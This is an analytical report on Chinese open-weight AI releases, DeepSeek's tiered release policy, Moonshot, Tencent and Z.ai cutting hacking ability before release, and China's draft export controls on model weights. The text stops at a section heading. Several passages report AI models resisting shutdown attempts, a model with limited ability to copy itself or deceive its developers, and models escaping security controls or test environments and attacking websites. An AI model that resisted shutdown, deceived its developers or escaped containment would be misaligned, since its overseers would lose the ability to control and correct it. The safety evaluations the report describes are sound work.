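Competition between the labs gives each of them a reason to keep publishing weights. If Z.ai withholds the weights of its best model while Moonshot publishes a better one, Z.ai loses free publicity and still can't charge much. Withholding weights would be far more profitable if all the labs did it together, but seven or eight companies would find that hard to arrange without help from the government.

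So far Thorbecke, who expected a mixture of open and closed models, has been closer to the outcome. The larger Chinese labs have moved between the two without abandoning open weights. ChinaTalk was right that the labs needed money, but it underestimated how much they could raise while publishing weights and didn't foresee that they would charge hosts. Its argument would be stronger if investors lost patience or American sanctions cut off payments from hosts.

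Paid weights could also undermine openness in a way neither of them discussed. Once Amazon, Alibaba Cloud and a dozen smaller hosts have contracts with Moonshot, they no longer need a public download, because Moonshot can send them the files directly. Publishing would then mainly serve researchers and companies that run the model themselves, who pay nothing. It would still bring Moonshot publicity, but a company about to list its shares might decide it already had enough.

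## Safety conditions on publishing weights

Labs already had commercial reasons to withhold weights, and on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek added a safety reason. Under its new risk policy, DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that matches the best closed models in a dangerous area such as hacking unless it can document a margin of safety. The company has not withheld any model's weights under the policy and says it will keep publishing weights. Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai had already begun weakening or checking their models before publication.

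### Why publication changes the risk

The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs filters, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that these filters don't necessarily come with a copy that someone runs elsewhere. A hospital running its own copy can install new filters, but a criminal would run the model without them. The trained refusals do come with the weights, though fine-tuning can remove them.

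A developer also can't recall weights once they have been downloaded, and if it later offers a safer version, the people it worries about most will keep the old one. Before publishing, a lab therefore has to allow for uses it hasn't thought of and tools that don't exist yet.

Tests of the public chatbot don't reliably show how a downloaded copy will behave. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and found that it sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. It did so much more often without the provider's filters, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, and that it was substantially safer than the April version. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation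 but agreed not to change or block the results.

### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal rules, which cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. It includes cases where a model copies or improves itself, deceives people or seeks power (赵 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, Beijing News).

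In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and the world's leading closed models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the conditions in the most detail.

| Level | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
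|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without filters and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

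A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis estimates how far below that line the risk would be with the safeguards in place. DeepSeek's staff record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. At L2 they must prioritize safeguards that still work after publication, which rules out relying on the company's own filters.

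For the test without filters, DeepSeek switches off its server-side protections and evaluates the bare model, which is closer to what a downloader would get. This test is required for every model intended for publication, according to 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), but IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists it only among the conditions for L2.

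DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights, so it could sell access without ever allowing downloads. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* says it may also include outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. This separation is a sensible precaution, but the committee is not independent of DeepSeek's commercial interests, since it includes product staff.

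The policy's main weakness is that DeepSeek has not set numerical thresholds for its red lines. It takes the red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and relies on expert judgement for the rest. With each model, DeepSeek will publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for the release. But it has not promised to publish the full safety-margin analysis for an L3 model, so outsiders might learn that DeepSeek considered the margin wide enough without learning how wide it was.

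### Three invented models

Suppose each area has one test, scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 60 | 50 | 55 | 40 | |
| Best closed model | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | |
| X | 55 | 45 | 50 | 35 | L1 |
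| Y | 70 | 45 | 50 | 35 | L2 |
| Z | 55 | 72 | 50 | 35 | L3 |

Model X is behind the best open-weight model in every area. DeepSeek could publish it after its standard evaluation, reasoning that a criminal can already download something better.

Model Y is the same except in cyberattacks, where it falls between the best open model and the best closed one. Its low scores elsewhere don't compensate for that. DeepSeek would have to do the red-line analysis, test Y without filters and get the committee's approval. DeepSeek might also release Y in stages.

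Model Z averages 53, far below the best closed model's 69, so it isn't a frontier model. But its score of 72 in chemistry and biology puts it at L3, so DeepSeek couldn't publish the weights without documenting a safety margin in that area. DeepSeek could also try to remove the knowledge behind that score and test the model again. A score of 60 would lower Z to L2, and a score below 50 would lower it to L1.

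### A rule that moves with the competition

Z could also drop a level while still giving as much help to someone making a weapon as it did when DeepSeek finished training it. If an American lab releases a closed model that scores 80 in chemistry and biology, Z is no longer at the frontier and becomes an L2 model. If another Chinese lab then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, Z becomes L1.

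This rule makes it harder for a lab to publish as it catches up with its closed rivals, and easier when they pull ahead. A lab that took the lead in all four areas would have every flagship at L3. There is therefore a safety reason, as well as commercial ones, to expect a Chinese lab to publish less if it takes the lead. An American slowdown would have a similar effect, because the closed models DeepSeek uses for comparison would stop improving while its own got better.

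The rule probably won't restrict DeepSeek much for now. Its V4.1-Flash is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, so a successor could improve a lot and still be at L1 in most areas. But general ability is an imperfect guide to dangerous ability, because a model can be unusually strong in one area, as Z is.

Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense if the aim is to measure how much harm a release would add. But a criminal also has to be able to run the model. Kimi K3 needs very expensive hardware. A model that was slightly worse at hacking but ran on a laptop would be L1, even though far more people could use it.

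The comparison also lets the least cautious lab set the standard for everyone else. Once one lab publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat anything weaker as L1. A series of releases, each only a little more capable than the last, could also add up to a large increase in risk. DeepSeek's staff are supposed to catch this when they record cumulative risk, but at L1 the policy doesn't require a red-line analysis.

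Anthropic bars DeepSeek from accessing its models, so DeepSeek may have to judge some of the leading closed models from results published by others. Those results often don't cover the abilities it needs to compare.

### What Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai did

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability during training. It found hacking material in its reinforcement learning tasks and in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material from both and kept the general coding data. Someone who downloads the model can't undo this by switching off a filter.

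K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the released model failed twice as many tasks (19% instead of 9.5%) but still solved about nine for every ten that the other version solved, so an attacker would lose fairly little help.

K3.1 Pro also did better on this test than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Moonshot also wanted to improve the model's general coding skill, which helps with hacking.

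Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the commitment would still let Moonshot keep raising the cyber capability of the best open-weight model until it matched them. K3.1 Pro would probably have been an L2 model for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's rules, because it beat K3, previously the strongest open-weight model overall.

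Tencent trained Hy4 to find and fix software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista's Reuters report, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The company's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher hacking risk, and its tests suggested that the model couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent also had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, review the model's risks.

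This distinction is hard to maintain, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Security teams also test their own systems by breaking into them, so a model that isn't trained to break into systems is less useful to them.

Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about the flaws it found. This gave defenders a head start without making the model less capable. But the warnings help only with those flaws, and only if the organisations fixed them in time.

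Someone with enough data and hardware could retrain a published model in the skills its developer left out. That takes more work than removing refusals, since the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can remove a model's risks completely.

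### Evidence of misuse

The clearest public report of misuse came from the security company CrowdStrike, which said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

The report is good evidence that criminals find these models useful, but weaker evidence that publishing the weights caused the harm. It is unclear whether the hackers ran their own copy or used someone's API. If they used DeepSeek's own service, withholding the weights would not have stopped them. They might also have carried out much the same attacks with another model or with ordinary hacking tools.

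On the other hand, the known cases could easily be a small part of the total. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for suspicious requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. When a criminal runs a copy on private hardware, the developer has no logs to check, so investigators may never find out that AI was involved.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent every kind of harm either. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their closed models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other sites. In these cases the models behaved dangerously while their developers or testers were in charge of them, and filters on user requests would do little to prevent that.

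### The case for publishing

Outside researchers can study a published model much more closely than one behind an API. They can examine the calculations inside it, change it and see what happens, and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. They can also test it without the developer's filters or permission. If V4-Pro had been closed, Concordia AI would have needed DeepSeek's help to compare the model's behavior with and without the filters.

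Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software for flaws, including old systems that get little attention. A small hospital or water company may not be on an American lab's list of trusted partners. DeepSeek adds that defences people can adapt themselves reduce dependence on a single provider that might fail.

Publishing a model's weights has real benefits, but it gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated. A staged release helps by giving defenders some time with the model first.

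The argument for publishing weights is stronger when the risk is hacking than when it is biological weapons. Programmers can fix software, so a model that helps them find thousands of flaws could leave it safer in the long run. Vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates, so a model that made biological weapons much easier to build would probably help attackers more than defenders. DeepSeek has separate levels for each area, so it could set a stricter red line for biology.

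Withholding a dangerous model also prevents less harm when other labs don't do the same. If DeepSeek withheld a model and Moonshot published an equally dangerous one, criminals would use Moonshot's, and researchers would lose access to DeepSeek's. But every lab can make this argument, and if they all accepted it, none of them would withhold anything.

### Safety, compliance or business

The safety measures may reflect real concern, pressure from the government or a wish to sell more. There is some evidence that the concern is real. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was testing its models for such risks, although it didn't publish the results. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do harm. Moonshot knowingly released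 a model that scored lower on the company's own test than it could have.

Chinese labs had previously disclosed little about safety. SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety-test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%). The count doesn't show how many models the companies tested privately, so some of the recent change may be in what they publish rather than in what they do.

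Government pressure is the most likely reason for the timing of DeepSeek's policy. In September a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. Draft export controls followed in October and could restrict "world-leading" language models, a category that looks a lot like DeepSeek's L3. A company that expects such rules has good reason to show that it can regulate itself. Foreign rules may also have mattered, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names almost the same four risk areas.

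But the draft can't easily explain what Moonshot and Z.ai did. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the draft came out, and would have had to choose the training data well before that. Z.ai did its reviews in the summer. Both companies may have known that rules were coming, or may have been reacting to the same dangers as the government.

The commercial explanation fits Alibaba best. Ding and Anderson mention the unpublished weights of its latest flagship alongside the other labs' safety measures. But Alibaba began switching between closed and open flagships about a year before the draft, which looks more like trying out ways to make money than following a safety rule.

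DeepSeek could also use its policy to disguise a business decision. The red lines have no numerical thresholds, and the company decides for itself how wide a margin is enough. It could cite safety as its reason for withholding a profitable model, or publish a dangerous one by claiming a margin that nobody else can check. Nothing suggests that it has done either.

Under DeepSeek's own rules, a model withheld at L3 should fall to L2 and then to L1 as closed and open rivals overtake it, and the safety case for keeping its weights private should weaken at each step. If DeepSeek still refused to publish the weights long after people could download a more dangerous model, safety would no longer be a convincing explanation.

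## China's proposed export controls on AI models

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring an export licence for the weights of the country's strongest models. Labs that publish their weights for anyone to download would get the licence automatically, and labs could sell access through an API without one. The only rule in force so far requires labs to register exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule in November. The draft would give the government a simple legal way to stop a large open release, but there is no sign that it has used the new rules to do so.

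### Support for open source, with conditions

Chinese leaders have encouraged open-source AI for almost a decade. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi Jinping still uses, to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. In the plan, the phrase meant sharing code and technical advances in general. The drafters could not have had open-weight chatbots in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the design that modern language models are based on.

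The government has been just as consistent about security. A 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. Webster explains that officials know the two can conflict but insist on having both. Labs can't determine from that principle which models are too dangerous to publish.

In July 2026 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that MOFCOM had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Two of the people said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones, according to Transpacifica. Two said the scope was still under discussion and that any limits might apply only to future models.

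The *Financial Times* also reported on the talks that month. Capacity's summary of its report, *China considers export controls on AI*, adds that officials discussed whether to let foreigners download weights and whether to let important training data leave the country. They also wanted to keep Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups. The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) dates this news to 21 July.

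These talks were probably part of the work on the October draft. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster later wrote that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in the post said the text had changed since an early version and now reflected several of the companies' concerns. That would explain why the published draft is much less strict on downloads than the July reports suggested, although the lawyers were quoted by a state outlet that was promoting the policy.

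Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and some observers took it as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. But Xi's second point was a call for risk awareness and control, and he closed by urging better measures against losing control of AI. Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control.

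Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes three aims that Beijing was trying to reconcile: competitive models, limited security risks, and control. Publishing weights helps with competitiveness but makes control harder.

### What Announcement 48 would add

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. The draft would amend the 2025 version, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, by MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Companies can't export prohibited technologies at all and need a licence to export restricted ones. According to ChinaTalk, additions in recent years have mostly concerned industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

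On 16 October the two ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions. The split between prohibited and restricted AI items is from *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Biomedicine and solar power | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| All | 14 | 26 | 40 |

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited AI items include software that writes malicious code and disguises it from defenders, if the software meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance AI agents for such systems, and models that companies offer as a service after training them on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data.

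The restricted items are more varied. They include AI tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation above a certain quality between Chinese and minority languages. Most have little to do with open-weight releases, but two directly concern large models.

One item covers models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model is exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the data. If officials measure the share in tokens, 0.1% can be a lot of data. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the allowance would have been 33 billion.

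The other item covers the core technology of the strongest models, whatever data they were trained on. It includes their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, and methods for training them efficiently and running them faster. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treats the two items as one, so that a large model would need a licence only if it had also been trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat them as separate, in which case many more models would need a licence.

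### The three triggers

A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

The FLOP threshold has little effect for now. The largest Chinese models known in October had used about a fifth of that much compute in training. A model like Alibaba's largest downloadable Qwen would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. MOFCOM seems to have borrowed the number from American rules. ChinaTalk notes that it appeared in a 2023 Biden executive order and is also in California's AI safety law.

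By 20 October, ChinaTalk had counted four Chinese models above the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Several other labs had models near or above 1 trillion, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. A lab could stay under the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The model might be weaker, but the lab could partly compensate by training it for longer.

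The ranking condition is by far the vaguest. It refers to results from major Chinese or foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any. Its open-ended list of categories includes overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. Rankings often disagree. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has at times been fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index but was 13th on Agent Arena. A cheap model far from the frontier could also reach the top ten for use because many people like it.

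The draft uses a model's rank at the time of export, so a model can drop out of the controls when competitors overtake it, much as it could move down a level under DeepSeek's own release policy. A model has few public rankings on the day it launches, so the controls might not apply if a lab published the weights immediately. If the lab launched the model on an API first and published the weights 12 days later, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, testers would have had time to rank it. Read literally, the draft could therefore be stricter on staged releases, even though they let outside testers look for dangers before anyone can download the weights.

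### What is already in force

The bans and licence requirements are still proposals. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still referred to a consultation draft on 3 December.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and also covers exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the government introduced registration together with a draft.

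A company has to register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- authorises someone abroad to use technology that is in China;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns or controls such technology; or
- does anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The third case would have covered Manus, a start-up that developed AI agents in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal undone after a security review. In future MOFCOM would learn of such a deal through registration, and under the final rules it could refuse a licence.

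Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report its recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). These requirements suit a sale to a known customer much better than a free download, where the lab can't name the recipients.

None of the first three cases clearly describes publishing weights. The closest is authorising use abroad, since an open licence lets people in any country use the model. ChinaTalk points out that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases or code shared within a corporate group. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

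Registration is officially meant to collect information and guard against risks, and is not a licence. But registering a release in advance also gives officials a chance to object before the weights are published, after which an objection would come too late.

### Which exports would need a licence

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to its published answers, which IT之家 reproduces, the controls on large models don't cover API access, apps, websites or online software services, even when they use a restricted model. The customer gets the model's output but not its weights. The controls also don't cover small versions that run on a user's own device.

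Putting a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that this applies even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property and runs the model itself. The company might qualify for an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud, an arrangement MOFCOM considers relatively low-risk.

The API exclusion may therefore help some labs less than it seems. A lab with enough chips in China could serve the whole world from there without a licence. A lab that is short of chips may want to serve foreign customers from a rented data centre in another country, which would require sending the weights there first. It is unclear whether rented servers would count as the company's own cloud. If they don't, the lab might need an ordinary Chinese licence for the weights, while the data centre's operator might need an American one for the chips.

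The proposed controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A restricted model whose weights are still private would need a licence for its first open-weight release, but MOFCOM promises to grant it automatically, more or less on filing. Everyone could then use the published weights without further permission from Beijing.

Even when licensing is automatic, the government has to issue the licence. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) makes this point about the draft's biomedical items, which would still need the same kind of approval. The government has not released all the details of how automatic licensing would work. Exporters might only have to fill in a short online form, or officials could add conditions, such as a safety evaluation, that take months to meet.

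The promise also applies only to restricted technologies. A lab couldn't get an automatic licence for a prohibited one, so much would depend on how officials classify a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a technology is designed mainly for sensitive uses, which would make a general coding model less likely to be prohibited. But in Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro could find and exploit many software flaws, and its successors will probably be better at it. If officials classified such a model as a prohibited hacking technology, they could block its release without changing the promise on open source.

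As drafted, the rules would make it easier for a Chinese lab to publish a model's weights than to send them privately to one foreign company. Suppose Moonshot wanted Amazon to host its next flagship model. To send Amazon the files privately, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, which MOFCOM could refuse. If Moonshot first published the weights under an automatic licence, Amazon could download them. This difference would discourage labs from replacing public releases with private contracts, which otherwise become more attractive once hosting companies agree to pay.

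The draft would also affect chipmakers' early access to models. DeepSeek reportedly chose to give Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, a head start with V4. Under the draft, a lab could still give Huawei a restricted model inside China without an export licence, but it would probably need one to send the same files to Nvidia in California. Sending a detailed specification might also require a licence, because the controls cover architecture as well as weights. Chinese chipmakers would therefore get a head start unless the lab applied for a licence to share the model abroad.

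### Three models under the draft

The table shows how the proposed rules would apply to three models, assuming that their APIs run on computers in China. The third model is hypothetical, with 9 billion parameters, and ranks first in the world for training efficiency but isn't in the top ten for anything else.

| Model | Trigger | API service | Private licence abroad | Public release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
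| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | Size, and probably ranking | Outside the controls | Ordinary licence while the weights are private | Automatic licence for the first release |
| GLM-5.4, 750 billion | Ranking, if it is in a top ten | Outside the controls | Ordinary licence if in a top ten | Automatic licence if in a top ten |
| Invented model, 9 billion | Ranking, on a literal reading | Outside the controls | Ordinary licence, except for use on a device | Automatic licence |

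K3.1 Pro is 40% over the size threshold, so its rank makes no difference. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the draft's exclusion for public technology would cover them if the draft became law now. The exclusion would not cover what Moonshot kept private, such as its training code. Hosts pay Moonshot partly for technical help and early access, and it might also need an export licence to provide these to an American host. That would give Beijing some control over the company's new source of income.

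GLM-5.4 is far below the size threshold and almost certainly below the FLOP threshold. If a tenth of its parameters were active for each token, Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 220 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether Z.ai needs a licence to export it therefore depends on its ranking. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. This claim helps market the model, but it could also help officials argue that it belongs in the top ten. If a foreign bank wanted a private copy, Z.ai would need a licence if the model was in the top ten on any major index on the day of delivery. Otherwise, Z.ai would only have to file the contract, as Chinese law already requires for freely exportable technology.

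The 9-billion-parameter model seems an unlikely target, and MOFCOM might well say that it isn't a "large model". But a literal reading of the ranking condition would treat a private sale of its weights like a private sale of K3.1 Pro's. If the developer only supplied a lightweight version to run on customers' phones, the on-device exclusion should apply, though MOFCOM hasn't defined it precisely. Moonshot can afford lawyers to work this out, but a small research group whose model happened to top a leaderboard might not realise that it had to ask.

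### What companies have done since October

By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use abroad. The broadcaster reported this on its social media account, and foreign readers learned of it from a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). "Approval" in the headline is too strong for a registration system.

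The post didn't name the models or the destination countries, as Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out. MiniMax gave slightly more detail, saying that its registration covered the publication and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

MiniMax's statement shows that at least one company registered open releases, although the four listed cases don't clearly require this. It also shows that a company can register models before release, so registration need not delay a launch. But the government presented the two companies as examples of a smooth procedure, and they may have had more help than others will get. DeepSeek's largest known model was also below the size threshold, so its registration doesn't show how officials would treat a model with 2 trillion parameters.

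Moonshot is a better test because it launched K3.1 Pro, which is clearly over the size threshold, a week after registration became compulsory. It published the weights on time, so officials did not prevent or noticeably delay the release.

It is unclear whether Moonshot registered. It may have registered without announcing it, or decided that a public release was not one of the four cases. It could also have ignored the rule, but that would have been a strange risk for a company preparing to list in Hong Kong. If Moonshot did register, the release shows that a model of this size can get through the interim system in less than three weeks. If it did not, the release shows only that the government tolerated it, which is weaker evidence of how the final rules will work.

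The draft may also partly explain a busy autumn for Chinese open-weight releases. ChinaTalk observes that labs have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because the controls wouldn't cover public technology. But Moonshot had published K3's weights just as quickly in July, so it didn't need the draft as a reason to release K3.1 Pro quickly.

### What Beijing may want from the controls

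The most alarming interpretation is that China is preparing to end the publication of its largest models. The triggers fit this interpretation, since the size threshold covers recent flagship models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and most major labs will probably cross it if their models keep growing. Safety is a plausible motive. In July, three months before the draft appeared, Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the *South China Morning Post* that as open models approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026).

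The promise of automatic licences suggests that the government does not want to end open releases soon. Officials included open weights in the list of favoured exports but left out private licensing of large models. They also let Moonshot publish its largest model while the interim system was in force. The fear that China will use export controls to close its models rests on what officials might do with the licence requirement later.

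Chinese officials present the draft as ordinary regulation. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the same argument in Global Times (2026), writing that China had revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* adds that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea also control exports of advanced technology.

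This is fair but incomplete. The United States used export controls to restrict Anthropic's strongest models in June, and the October draft promises more lenient treatment for open releases. But the immediate registration requirement was new, as was the idea of licensing a model because of its size or rank. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors called the draft "more than routine maintenance". He noted that it targets industries where China has a growing advantage, and saw it as a sign that Beijing will keep acting even while relations with the West are steadier.

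Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of models, but isn't doing so now. China has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. That gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system, even if it never refused a licence.

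A licence system would add a good deal even if, as Webster wrote in August, the government could already stop companies from publishing weights by legal or other means. An official could presumably have asked Moonshot privately not to publish. Under a licence system, MOFCOM would learn in advance what each lab planned to send abroad, and officials would have a regular procedure for refusing. They could also stop one model while approving others. A refusal under a published rule would be easier to defend abroad than a private warning.

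Open weights are also a weaker bargaining tool than rare earths. A factory uses up its magnets and has to buy more, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it for as long as it likes. Beijing could only threaten to withhold future models, and withholding them would take months to do harm. It also couldn't restrict an open model to friendly countries. MOFCOM has promised extra help with exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but anyone can download public weights. If the government wanted to reward particular countries with its best models, it would first have to keep those models private.

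The controls also have the more immediate aim of keeping companies and their unpublished technology in China. The *Global Times* complains that American investment rules led a leading Chinese AI video company to close its Shenzhen business and move its team and technology to the United States. The Manus deal and the talks the *Financial Times* described in July raised the same concern. The registration cases fit this aim closely because they mostly involve sales, licences and changes of ownership.

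The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is more likely to keep the power to restrict open releases in reserve than to end them soon, and that the controls are aimed more immediately at foreign takeovers and private transfers. That could change if Chinese labs caught up with or overtook American ones. More of their models would then rank in the top ten, and the government would have more to lose by letting competitors examine them. The final rules on automatic licences will matter more than the thresholds, because they will determine whether officials can delay a release and on what grounds.

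The first licence refusal may be hard for outsiders to recognise, because the lab could launch its model as a closed service instead. That would need no licence and would look like a commercial decision. Such a launch could resemble that of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which was released without weights on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. Alibaba had kept several earlier flagships closed for business reasons, and nothing suggests that MOFCOM was involved in this case.

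## What users lose if Chinese weights stop coming

If Chinese open-weight releases ended, whether because of a refused licence or a commercial decision, every copy already downloaded would keep working. Users would miss out on later models, and that loss would grow every month. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints might hardly notice for a year, while one that sells a coding assistant would soon need another supplier. The US government could also end the supply by restricting who may use Chinese models. In November 2026, two House committees recommended such restrictions for government systems and critical infrastructure, but the restrictions are not law.

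### Who builds on Chinese models

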